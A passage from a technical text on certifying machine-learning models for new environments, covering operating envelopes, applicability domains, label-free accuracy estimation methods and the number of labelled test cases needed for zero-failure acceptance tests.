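Few models have a governing equation to check their predictions against, but all have training data, so a certifier can check whether the target environment resembles those data. This check needs only a description of the target or a sample of its inputs. It produces an operating envelope, the set of environments for which the model is fit. Nobody can list them all, so certifiers define the envelope by a measurable rule, such as "every environment within a certain distance of the training data". Such a rule is useful only if the model's error rises with the distance.

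### Envelopes drawn from a description

The simplest envelope is a range for each condition. If the training roads had between 2 and 8% trucks, a road with 12% is outside the envelope. *LARD 2.0* (2026), an image dataset for systems that find the runway during landing, sorts runways into those inside a described operating domain and an extended group near its boundary. Its experiments measure what the extended group contributes by comparing detectors trained with and without it.

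Checking the range of each condition separately misses combinations that are absent from the training data. Traffic recordings may include rain and darkness, but no rain after dark. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. Its training images showed both animals and both settings, but no huskies in snow or wolves in towns.

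A certifier can look for gaps in the training data before anyone has collected data from the new environment. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) considers a mission to a place for which no images exist yet. The planners know only the camera angle and the biome (the type of landscape and vegetation), so they pick the model whose training data best cover both.

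### An aircraft detector moved north

The team's main example is a neural network that decides whether an aerial image contains an aircraft. The network was trained on about 22,000 images of Southern California, and the operator wanted to use it in Northern California, where the team had about 10,000 images. The summary of results gives the required accuracy as 97%, though another slide gives 98%. The network reached 93% on the northern images. Because the team had labels for those images, it could check whether comparing the inputs would have revealed the shortfall in advance.

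Distances between raw images are hard to interpret, so the team compared compressed versions.

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the image.
2. Reduce each list to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the compressed images vary most.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of bell-shaped clouds, to the resulting points from each region.
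4. Calculate how far apart the two fitted distributions are.

The result is the transfer distance. The team intends it to serve as the divergence in the Ben-David bound, but it is a different quantity, so the bound does not apply to it. The measure in step 4 was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of p/q over cases drawn from the first distribution, where p and q are the probabilities of each case under the first and second distributions. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit.

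To set a limit on the distance, the team split the southern images into parts and calculated the distances between them. A target is beyond the limit if it is farther from the southern images than the parts usually are from one another. The distances between southern parts averaged −11.8 with a spread of 3.77, and those from south to north averaged −12.1 with a spread of 4.39. The team treats larger magnitudes as farther apart, so it concluded that the north lies beyond the limit. A true Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot be negative, so the minus sign is probably an artefact of the calculation.

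These numbers are weak evidence for this conclusion. If the distances are normally distributed with those spreads as standard deviations, the two distributions overlap by about 92%. If a certifier set the limit at a magnitude of about 18, so that 5% of southern comparisons exceeded it, only about 9% of northern comparisons would exceed it. A certifier with one northern sample would therefore have about a 91% chance of admitting a detector that makes more than twice as many errors as the operator allows.

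In *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*, Cody, Adams and Beling (2021) repeated the analysis with another network and obtained positive distances. The average distance was 5.60 between southern samples and 5.97 from south to north, which is 7% higher. Accuracy fell from nearly 98% to nearly 85%, so the error rate rose about sevenfold. They say the small rise in distance corresponds to a slight drop in accuracy, but they also say that an error of 15% instead of 2% would count as failure in defence work.

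Distance and error did correlate within the northern images. The aircraft that the classifier missed had a divergence of 1.99 from southern aircraft, compared with 0.94 for those it found. For images without aircraft, the figures were 3.11 for the misclassified and 2.34 for the rest. The result suggests that unusual images are harder to classify, but it doesn't predict accuracy in advance, because sorting images into these groups requires labels.

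Splitting one source at random is also a poor way to set a limit. The parts all come from the same environment, so the distances between them reflect only sampling noise. This noise shrinks as the number of images grows, so the limit depends on sample size rather than on how much change the model can tolerate. Hardly any new environment exceeds the limit when there are too few images, and every one does when there are enough.

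### Counting missing combinations

The same project used a second measure, which Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) published separately. It lists every combination of conditions that occurs in the target and finds the share that never occurs in the source:

*share missing = combinations in the target but not the source ÷ combinations in the target.*

A share of 0 means that the source contains every combination the target does, and 1 means that it contains none of them.

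For the aircraft images, the conditions were twelve colour statistics: the average and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. The team sorted each statistic into three bins, low, middle and high, and paired each bin with the class of the image, aircraft or no aircraft. That gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs. The southern images contain 60 of them and the northern images 67. Eight of the northern pairs (12%) are missing from the southern images, but only one of the southern pairs (2%) is missing from the northern images.

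The direction of the difference matches the detectors' performance. Lanus, Lee and Freeman report that accuracy did not drop when a model was moved from the northern region to the southern one. But two regions provide only one comparison, and the direction would match by chance half the time.

The list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage. All eight involve aircraft. Four are aircraft in images with low red, green, blue or overall brightness, and the other four are aircraft in images where red, blue, hue or brightness varies strongly. A reader can tell from the list, but not from a distance of 5.97, that they need to collect pictures of aircraft in dark scenes.

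However, the certifier needs northern labels to know which images contain aircraft. All those colour ranges also occur in southern images without aircraft, so comparing single conditions without labels would have revealed no gap. Comparing combinations of several colour statistics might still have revealed one.

The team then searched for combinations of five conditions and found 157 northern images with at least one combination that the southern set lacked. It added these to the training data, retrained the detector and scored it on the remaining northern images. For comparison, it did the same with 157 northern images chosen at random. It also fine-tuned the network on 80% of the northern images, retraining only the last convolutional layer.

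| Northern images used in training | Number | Accuracy in the north |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.93 |
| Random | 157 | 0.95 |
| Missing combinations that include the class | 146 | 0.96 |
| All missing combinations | 157 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning on 80% of the images | about 8,000 | 0.98 |

A gain of four percentage points from 1.6% of the northern images is encouraging for an agency that can label only a few images. But part of the advantage over random images may come from the scoring, because removing 157 unusual images makes the test easier. If the detector retrained on random images got all 157 wrong, leaving them out would raise its accuracy from 95% to about 96.5%, which is most of the difference. Scoring both detectors on the same northern images, fixed beforehand, would have settled the question.

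The targeted images bring the detector to exactly the required 97%. Only fine-tuning would have met a 98% requirement, and it took about 8,000 labelled images from the target environment, which is far from minimal.

A coverage figure depends heavily on which conditions somebody recorded and how they binned them. Twelve statistics with three bins each have 192,456 possible five-way combinations, and finer bins would give many more, so a missing share of 12% has no fixed meaning and cannot be converted into an error rate. Lanus, Lee and Freeman describe one way to choose the conditions. They left particular conditions out of training on RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft, and measured the effect on the F1 score. Coverage of the biome and the hour of day made a clear difference (p = 0.0002 and 0.0012). Coverage of the maximum camera angle had no clear effect (p = 0.37),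 so they had less reason to include it in the envelope.

The measure also counts a pair of features, such as darkness and an aircraft, as covered if just one image contains both. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore studied how often combinations occur. In their pilot study, uneven frequencies sometimes improved performance and sometimes worsened it, and adding data did not reliably remove the effect.

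### Applicability domains for chemicals

Chemical regulators have had a version of the operating envelope for two decades. They use models that predict properties such as toxicity from a substance's chemical structure. In 2004, member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on principles for validating these models, one of which is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability". OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) describes this domain as the range of structures and responses within which the model predicts with a given reliability. Under the framework, developers choose how to draw the boundary.

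Under the framework, approving a model does not approve its predictions, because a valid model can still produce unacceptable ones. An assessor first checks whether the substance lies inside the model's domain. If it is clearly outside, the assessor should disregard the prediction unless there is a good reason to use it, such as when no laboratory test is technically possible. Near the boundary, the assessor judges the prediction's reliability separately, based partly on how well the model predicts similar substances. According to the framework, a narrower domain generally improves measured performance. A certifier should therefore ask for both the accuracy inside the domain and the share of intended uses that fall inside it.

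Many developers draw the boundary with a quantity called leverage. If x lists a substance's p chemical descriptors and X is the table of descriptors for the n training substances, the leverage is

*h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.*

Leverage increases as a substance departs from the training data, and it takes into account which descriptors usually vary together. *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* (2026) uses a cut-off of 3(p + 1)/n, which is 0.166 for its 40 descriptors (p) and 740 training compounds (n). Of 212 test compounds, 199 fell inside the domain. The model explained 64% of the variation in the measurements for these compounds and 16% for the 13 outside.

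This is weaker evidence for the boundary than it looks, because only nine of the 13 compounds outside it exceeded the leverage cut-off. The other four were counted as outside because the model's errors on them were unusually large. Nobody could have excluded those four without labels, and excluding the compounds with the largest errors makes the model look more accurate inside the boundary even if the boundary is useless.

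Other developers set the limit differently. *Titania* (2025), a tool for predicting molecular properties, uses only the shorter-than-average distances between training compounds and sets the limit at their mean plus half their standard deviation. The half is an empirical default. *From QSAR to deep learning* (2026) requires a minimum number of training compounds that are at least as similar to the new one as the 75th percentile of similarities within the training set. Neither formula includes an error rate. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (2025) found no explicit domain for 32 of the thyroid disruption models it covers, about 37%.

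### Areas of applicability on maps

Ecologists often train a model on a few hundred field sites and then use it to predict for every grid square of a continent. *Predicting into unknown space* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) proposes a way to mark the squares where the model's measured error can be expected to hold.

1. Rescale each input so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data.
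2. Multiply each input by its importance to the model, so that an irrelevant one cannot make a place look unusual.
3. Find the distance, in these rescaled inputs, to the nearest training site.
4. Divide it by the average distance between pairs of training sites.

In the illustration, the new site is 2.46 from the nearest training site, slightly more than the average distance of 2.29 between training sites. The dissimilarity index is the ratio of these two distances, 1.07.

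The limit comes from cross-validation, in which the developer divides the sites into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index of every training site relative to the nearest site in a different group. The developer has measured the error at these levels of dissimilarity. Places with an index within that range form the area of applicability. The 2020 preprint sets the limit at the 95th percentile of the training values.

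*Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) describes the version published in 2021 as using the largest value that is not an outlier. An outlier is a value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile, so with lower and upper quartiles of 0.1 and 0.3, the rule ignores values above 0.6. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) applies this rule on a 100-metre grid to find where in the Carpathian Mountains its forest model can be used.

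This limit is better supported than the one in the aircraft study because it comes with a measured error. Meyer and Pebesma tested it on 972 simulated tasks for which they knew the true answer everywhere. With the limit at the 95th percentile, the average difference between the true error inside the area and the cross-validation error was close to zero. In one simulated map of Europe with 50 training sites, the cross-validation error was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside.

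How the developer forms the groups changes both the area and the estimated error. In another simulation, 500 sites lay in 50 tight clusters. Random groups gave an estimated error of 0.021, valid in a small area close to the clusters. Leaving out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.039 over a much larger area. The true errors were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was about right for its own area. A developer who reported the error from random groups with the larger area would have understated the true error by about half.

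Because the index depends only on the nearest site, one isolated site can bring a whole region inside the area. Schumacher and colleagues instead count the training sites within the limit. In their simulations with randomly placed sites, an error estimate based on this count explained 74% of the variation in true error inside the area, and one based on the index explained 57%. For clustered sites, the figures were 71% and 40%. In their map of plant diversity in South America, the western Amazon had a low index but few similar training sites, which suggests larger errors there than the index alone would.

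Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, simulated the harder case of a model trained in one part of the Amazon basin and used in another. Even cross-validation that held out whole blocks of land underestimated the error in the new region. Restricting the predictions to the area of applicability brought the estimate closer to the true error.

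*OT on the Map* (2026) extends the idea to models that work on photographs. It colours a world map by each region's distance from the training country, measured using both image features and location, and finds that these distances largely explain how performance varies between regions. The set of countries with the smallest joint distance to Brazil differed from the list of its nearest individual matches, because countries that complemented one another covered Brazil better. The colours are relative, so a certifier can use them to rank places but still has to decide what distance is too great.

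### What similar inputs can hide

None of these measures detects a conditional shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as when trucks change what an occupancy reading means. Linnenbrink and colleagues warn of the same problem for maps. If the model lacks an important input, a distant region may resemble the training data in the inputs it does have, even though the relation between inputs and output is different there.

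Cody and colleagues describe a subtler case in their 2021 paper. A classifier distinguished healthy from damaged hydraulic actuators with 98% accuracy. After technicians took the actuator apart and rebuilt it, the classifier did little better than guessing. The Hellinger distance between sensor readings before and after the rebuild was 0.22 for the healthy state and 0.54 for the damaged state. In service, nearly all readings come from healthy machines. If 1% come from damaged ones, the distance for all readings together is 0.22, the same as for healthy readings alone. An operator would see the modest change but not the larger one that made the classifier fail. Estimating even the modest change reliably took at least 300 readings from the rebuilt machine.

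A large distance doesn't prove that the model is wrong either. Meyer and Pebesma say that the model's errors may be small outside the area, but nobody has evidence about them. They add that their simulated answers depended closely on the inputs, so most errors came from gaps in the training data. Where the inputs predict the answer only weakly, the index will track the error less closely. The near-perfect agreement they found between index and error is therefore close to a best case, and a certifier shouldn't expect it with traffic or hospital data.

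### Validating a threshold

A certifier who has labelled data from several environments can choose the distance limit by measurement. For each held-out environment, the certifier calculates its distance from the remaining training data and the model's error, and sets the limit below the distance at which errors become unacceptable. The certifier then needs to test the limit on environments that were not used to choose it. If the model passes in every test environment inside the envelope, and these are a random sample of all environments in the envelope, the earlier calculation from the number of environments gives an upper bound on how often the model can fail there.

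Developers can do something similar for individual predictions. *QSAR Models for Predicting Oral Bioavailability and Volume of Distribution* (2025) scores each validation compound by its average similarity to the three closest training compounds, then reports how precise the predictions are at different cut-offs. Schumacher and colleagues calculate the cross-validation error at successive levels of training-data density and fit a curve that can only fall as density rises. Users can then decide how much error they can tolerate, read the required density off the curve, and discard predictions made at lower densities.

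The curve of error against distance is reliable only over the range of distances in the validation data. An agency that holds out one Californian freeway at a time learns how error grows over the distances between Californian freeways. If the Tennessee road is farther from the Californian data than any of those distances, the agency has to extrapolate, and the road belongs outside the envelope until somebody collects labels there.

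Cody and colleagues suggested in 2020 that operators revise the limit over a system's life, using data from successful missions. The revision should also use data from failures, because successes far from the training data can justify raising the limit but not lowering it.

Linnenbrink and colleagues point out that only a random sample of labelled cases from the prediction area gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy there. The envelope helps the certifier decide where to draw that sample. If 70% of the Tennessee readings fall inside the envelope, the agency can run the 29-case test on that 70% alone. For the other 30%, it needs a separate sample or another way to estimate the traffic.

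## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs

An operating envelope can show that a new environment resembles the training data, but not how often the model will be wrong there. Suppose an agency in Tennessee has thousands of detector readings from its own road but no true densities for them. It can run the model on those readings and use one of several methods to estimate its accuracy from the results. None of these methods works for every kind of shift, as the hospital example showed, so the certifier has to know what each one assumes.

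### Reweighting the source errors

Importance weighting reweights the labelled source cases to evaluate a trained model rather than to train a new one. It assumes covariate shift and needs source cases of every kind found in the target.

For example, a model might use detector readings to classify a road as congested or not. The source data contain 1,000 labelled cases, 900 in light traffic and 100 in heavy traffic. The model misclassifies 18 of the light-traffic cases and 20 of the heavy-traffic ones, so its source error is 3.8%. On the target road, half the readings come from heavy traffic. Each case's weight is its group's share of the target inputs divided by that group's share of the source inputs, which gives 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for light traffic and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for heavy traffic. The weighted number of errors is 18 × 0.56 + 20 × 5, or about 110, so the estimated target error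 is 11%.

Extreme weights make the estimate unreliable. If only 5 of the 1,000 source cases came from heavy traffic, each would have a weight of 100, and a single error among them would move the estimate by 10 percentage points. Statisticians measure this effect with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 360 in the first version of the example and 20 in the second.

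Real inputs have many variables, so the certifier has to estimate the weights, commonly by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives a source case probability p of coming from the target, that case's weight is p/(1 − p). The better the classifier separates the two environments, the more the weight concentrates on a few cases.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) weights the source cases without estimating a ratio for every input. It divides the values of each input variable, and of the model's output, into ten bins, then looks for weights that give the source the same share of cases in each bin as the target. Many sets of weights would do this, and the method picks the most even one, which limits extreme values. It still assumes that some single model could do well in both environments, which is the same condition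 as a small λ in the Ben-David bound.

One test used 292 shifts made by splitting three datasets on one variable at a time. The estimated error was off by about one percentage point on average, but each source included a tenth of the target's kind of case, which guarantees overlap. A harder test used US census records and applied a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 to other states and years. Where the move raised the model's error by 24 to 34 points, the estimate was off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16 to 19 for three other weighting methods. The method also flagged 98% of the census shifts as harmful, but all of them were harmful, so flagging every shift would have scored 100%. On the 292 constructed shifts, some of which were harmless, it flagged 77% of the harmful ones and 6% of the harmless ones.

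Faulty data can mislead any weighting method. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on these estimates has mostly made strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and considers cases where the population changes and the data deteriorate together. A detector that reports too little occupancy would make heavy traffic look light. The model in the example does best in light traffic, so importance weighting would then lower the estimated error, even though the faulty readings were probably raising the actual error.

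### Counting unconfident predictions

Most classifiers give each possible answer a probability and return the most probable one. The probability of that answer is the model's confidence. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence over the target inputs, but neural networks tend to be overconfident, so this estimate is usually too high.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which counts predictions instead of averaging them.

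1. Run the model on labelled source cases that it was not trained on, and find its error, say 40 wrong out of 1,000.
2. Find the confidence that exactly 40 of those 1,000 cases fall below, say 0.62.
3. Run the model on the target inputs and count how many fall below 0.62.
4. If 110 out of 1,000 do, report an estimated target error of 11%.

The method assumes only that the number of predictions below the threshold still matches the number of errors after the shift, so the 40 unconfident source cases need not be the 40 wrong ones. Checking this assumption requires target labels.

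It often holds well enough. On new photographs of the classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection, a version of the method using a related measure of uncertainty was off by 0.8 points on average, while average confidence was off by 6. But the method did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of object, as when a model trained to recognise dogs from some breeds is tested on others. In one such test its estimates were off by 18 points on average, and every other method in the comparison did worse. A new environment can easily contain new kinds of familiar objects, so this failure matters more to a certifier than the success on photographs.

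Rare classes cause a further problem, because models trained mostly on one class tend to be overconfident when they predict it and underconfident about the others. Suppose a model is right on 99% of healthy patients and 39% of ill ones, with an average confidence of 94% for the healthy and 84% for the ill. In a source where 10% of patients are ill, accuracy and average confidence are both 93%, so confidence appears to be an exact estimate of accuracy. In a target where half are ill, the estimate would be 89% and the true accuracy 69%.

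Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each class and combine several measures of it. This also lets them estimate sensitivity, the share of ill patients that a model finds, which usually matters more to a hospital than accuracy. Across 6,572 test settings in six tasks, their tool reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half when outlining structures in images. They say that it gives no guarantee for individual predictions.

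### Source and target accuracy on one line

The methods so far apply to one model at a time, but comparing many models reveals a regularity that theory did not predict. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and measured their accuracy in both source and target environments. They plotted accuracy on the probit scale, which replaces each percentage with a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. For satellite images from later years, source accuracy explained 98% of the variation in target accuracy among 162 models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

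Where models' source and target accuracies fall along such a line, the model with the best source score is also the best choice for the target. But target accuracy is usually lower than source accuracy, and finding the line's slope and height requires target labels. Some shifts have no such line. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models that were all about 95% accurate on the source ranged from roughly 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy.

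The correlation between source and target accuracy can reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned over 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the correct label. When they added errors to the training labels and let the models fit those labels perfectly, models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The correlation was positive without the label errors, and positive but weaker when the models did not fit the faulty labels completely.

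A model can fit a wrong label only by using features irrelevant to the answer. Each of these features does little harm in the source environment, but a new environment may shift many of them at once, and the small effects add up. Sanyal and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's target error can grow with the number of irrelevant features it uses. More data don't necessarily help, because a larger training set with the same share of wrong labels has more of them to memorise. In their simulations, adding such data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy.

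A certifier can check for part of this by asking for the model's accuracy on its own training labels. If that accuracy is 100% and the labels are known to contain errors, the source score is a poor basis for choosing between models.

### Agreement between models

When two networks trained on the same data from different random seeds disagree on a target input, at least one of them is wrong. A simple method uses their disagreement rate as the error estimate. It assumes that a large group of such networks would be calibrated in the target, so that an answer given by 80% of them is right 80% of the time. The assumption fails when the networks share too many mistakes. For example, two skin-cancer models that both rely on surgeons' ink marks would agree on every unmarked cancer and both be wrong. In tests by Garg and colleagues, the method was off by 24 points on images of digits from other collections.

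*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared how often many pairs of networks agreed in the source with how often they agreed in the target. Whenever target accuracy was linearly related to source accuracy, agreement was too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a certifier can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

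For a model with 60% source accuracy, the agreement line predicts 54.8% accuracy on the satellite images, and the true accuracy line gives 53.1%. The gap is larger on a rebuilt version of a standard photograph test. There, for a source accuracy of 95%, the agreement line predicts 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. On the shifts where the points fell on a line, the full method was off by 2 percentage points or less on average.

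Unlike most others, this method can reveal when its estimate is unreliable. On the hospital slides where accuracy was scattered, agreement was scattered too, so a certifier would have known not to trust the estimate. However, nobody has shown that the lines must match. They have been observed to match for neural networks, but didn't for other kinds of model, such as random forests. The certifier also needs a collection of networks trained on the source data, which the developer of a single finished model may not have.

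### A critic trained to disagree

A certificate needs an upper limit on the error, and an estimate that is right on average is too low about half the time. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore look for the highest plausible error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree on target inputs.

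For any critic, the disagreement discrepancy D is its rate of disagreement with the model in the target minus the rate in the source. If the critic were always correct, these rates would be the model's error rates, and the target error would equal the source error plus D. The correct answers are unknown, but if some critic's D is at least as large as that of an always-correct critic, the source error plus that critic's D is an upper bound on the target error.

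The procedure runs as follows.

1. Take the scores that the finished model gives to each class, and use them as the critic's inputs. The critic is a simple linear classifier.
2. Train it on unlabelled inputs from both environments, several times from different starting points, and keep the critic with the largest D.
3. Measure D again on inputs held back from the critic's training, and measure the model's error on labelled source cases.
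4. Add an allowance for sampling error.

With *n* source cases and *m* target inputs, the bound is

*target error ≤ source error + D + √((n + 4m) × ln(1/δ) / (2nm)),*

with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the model's source error is 4%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 15% of target inputs. D is then 13 points. For 5,000 cases from each environment and a confidence of 99%, the allowance is 4.8 points, so the target error is at most 21.8%. With only 68 target inputs, as in some of the published tests, the allowance alone would be at least 18 points.

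The bound is "almost" provable because it assumes that the correct answers' discrepancy is no larger than the critic's, which the certifier cannot verify. Apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. Rosenfeld and Garg think it reasonable because they choose the critic to maximize its discrepancy, whereas the correct answers aren't chosen that way. They also cite evidence that a simple classifier built on a network's internal features can often do well in a new environment. Their bound is much tighter than the Ben-David bound because it considers only the worst critic of one model, rather than the worst pair of classifiers in a whole class.

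The condition is likely to fail if the developer used target inputs to train the model's features to look alike in both environments. A critic can then barely distinguish the two environments, so D is small whatever the error. A conditional shift can also invalidate the bound, because the method assumes that the same rule gives the correct answers in both environments. If each occupancy reading is equally common in California and Tennessee, every critic has a true D of zero, and the bound is just the source error plus the allowance, no matter how much the trucks change what a reading means.

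Across 11 image datasets, the bound held for 99% of the tested shifts when the developer had not trained the features to look alike, and for 75% when the developer had. In the first group, it differed from the true error by 15 points on average. Average thresholded confidence differed by only 6.7 points, but it underestimated the true error in 70% of those shifts, so a certifier who used it as a limit would have been too optimistic in those cases.

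### A flaw in the critic's training

The bound's reliability depends on how well the search for a critic works. A computer cannot maximise a count of disagreements by small adjustments, so Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic on a smooth substitute, called a loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) that with more than two classes, this loss can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data.

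Suppose a group of similar inputs makes up 10% of the target and 6% of the source. A critic that disagreed with the model on the whole group would add 4 points to D. But with ten classes, the critic that minimises the loss agrees with the model on this group, which leaves those 4 points out of D. The bound then looks tighter but may no longer be valid. With ten classes, this happens for any group whose share of the source is between about 56% and 100% of its share of the target. *ODD* (2025), a later refinement intended to tighten the bound, used a loss with the same flaw.

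The proposed repair is to penalise the critic on target inputs by −log(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to the model's answer. Marchant and colleagues present a proof that this loss leads to the largest D if data are unlimited and the critic can take any form. But the loss controls only p. In the example, the best value of p is 0.375, and a critic that spread the other 0.625 evenly over nine classes would still rank the model's answer first. The experiments therefore support the repair better than the proof does. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model.

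Since neither loss is always better, a cautious certifier could train critics with both and use the larger D. Even then, the stated confidence may be too high, because with either loss the bounds failed more often than permitted when the permitted failure rate was small.

### Different winners in different tests

It is hard to choose an estimator from published results because teams usually test a method they invented. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also propose their own method in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, but they had no reason to favour one older method over another. The table compares the average errors they found for four older methods, in percentage points, with those Garg and colleagues reported.

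| Images | Tested by | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Two-model disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Garg and colleagues | 16.0 | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Digits | Li, Zhao and colleagues | 6.9 | 2.0 | 25.1 | 13.8 |
| Small photographs | Garg and colleagues | 5.7 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Small photographs | Li, Zhao and colleagues | 11.6 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 12.7 |
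| Satellite images | Garg and colleagues | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Satellite images | Li, Zhao and colleagues | 3.7 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |

Thresholded confidence was the best of the four methods throughout the first study. In the second, it was the best on satellite images but the worst on small photographs, and on digits its error was seven times that of plain average confidence. The two teams used some different networks, and the second team also scored models at various stages of training. An agency's own model could differ from the models in both studies by at least as much as those differed from each other.

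The new method compares the model's predictions with those of CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and captions. It first rescales CLIP's confidence to match the model's, then blends the two sets of predictions and counts how often the model's predictions fit the blend poorly. Over 18 groups of shifts, its accuracy estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with about 8.5 for thresholded confidence and 13.8 for importance weighting, though it was the best method in only 6 of the 18. Replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones raised the average error only to 8.1 points, so CLIP's outside knowledge contributes less than one would expect from the method's design.

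*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains an accuracy estimator on earlier models whose accuracy under various shifts is known, then applies it to new models. This assumes that a new model will lose accuracy in the same way as the earlier ones. Garg and colleagues had tried a simpler version, in which they fitted a line relating the drop in confidence to accuracy on one kind of shift. On unfamiliar kinds of object, fitting the line reduced the average error from 24 points to 13, but thresholded confidence had an average error of 10 points without a fitted line.

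### Ranking, rejecting and accepting

Ranking candidate models tolerates the most error in accuracy estimates, because estimates that are all 10 points too high still put the models in the right order. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for a new hospital without using its labels to score them. After training a small classifier on top of each model, they got the order right in all three tests, except for two adjacent models swapped in one test.

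Ranking the candidates by source score worked about as well as ranking them by the label-free score. It gave a perfect order when the source had 7,506 labelled test cases, but did worse than the label-free score in one of the other two tests. The label-free method had a clearer advantage when source labels were scarce. In one test with 100 source labels, its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the source score. The evidence covers only one disease and one target hospital, and the team used labels to give the target images the same share of pneumonia cases as the source, which a real hospital could not do. Even if the ranking is correct, the best candidate may not be good enough.

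Estimates can also justify stopping a deployment until someone has investigated. Marchant and colleagues used a critic to detect harmful shifts in heart-disease data with five levels of severity. On the same scale as the c-statistic, it scored 0.98 at separating harmful shifts from ordinary samples with 20 unlabelled patients, and 0.91 with 10. Thresholded confidence underestimates error more often than it overestimates it, so an estimated error well above the permitted limit is a good reason to hold the model back. A high bound from a critic shows only that the error might be high, so a rejection on that ground should be attributed to insufficient evidence.

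None of these methods can support acceptance alone. A low error estimate may be too optimistic, and adding a safety margin does not reliably fix this. Rosenfeld and Garg chose margins for the older methods using all but one dataset, and on the remaining dataset the margins were less reliable than intended. Their own bound has the right form for a certificate, with the critic's condition as part of A. But if the bound is typically 15 points above the true error, a model that is wrong 2% of the time would get a bound of about 17% and fail a 10% limit. The 29-case test could pass that model at the same limit, and it needs no assumption about how the two environments are related.

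## How many labelled cases from the new environment are enough

To run the 29-case test in Tennessee, the agency would pick readings at random from its road and have people work out the true densities from video. It would count the model as wrong whenever the model's estimate was off by more than an agreed amount, such as 10 vehicles per kilometre. The number of readings needed depends on the error rate the agency wants to certify and on the model's actual error rate.

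### The zero-failure rule

The 29-case calculation works for any limit p and confidence 1 − d. The certifier needs enough cases n for (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that a model with error rate p gets them all right, to be at most d. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

*n ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − p).*

For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the certifier needs 59 cases without an error. At this confidence, 3/p closely approximates the number of cases needed. Raising the confidence to 99% increases that number by about half, to 90 for the 5% limit.

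This is a special case of the binomial rule that Priye and colleagues use, which also covers tests that allow a few errors, as long as the certifier fixes the number beforehand. These are the numbers of cases needed at 95% confidence:

| Limit on error | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

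The number of cases needed does not depend on the length of the road or the size of the model. A network with a billion parameters needs the same 59 cases as a model with two, as long as its training ended before the test. The number does depend heavily on the limit set on the error rate. A limit of one in a million would require about three million cases without an error, which is why certifiers of very safe systems use records of earlier operation.

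### Good models that fail the test

The 59-case test protects road users from bad models, but developers can easily fail it with a model that meets the 5% limit. A model with a true error of 2% passes with probability 0.98 to the power 59, or about 30%. For an 80% chance of passing, a model needs a true error of about 0.4%.

A test that allows some errors gives good models a better chance of passing but requires more labels. In every test below, a model with a true error rate of 5% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

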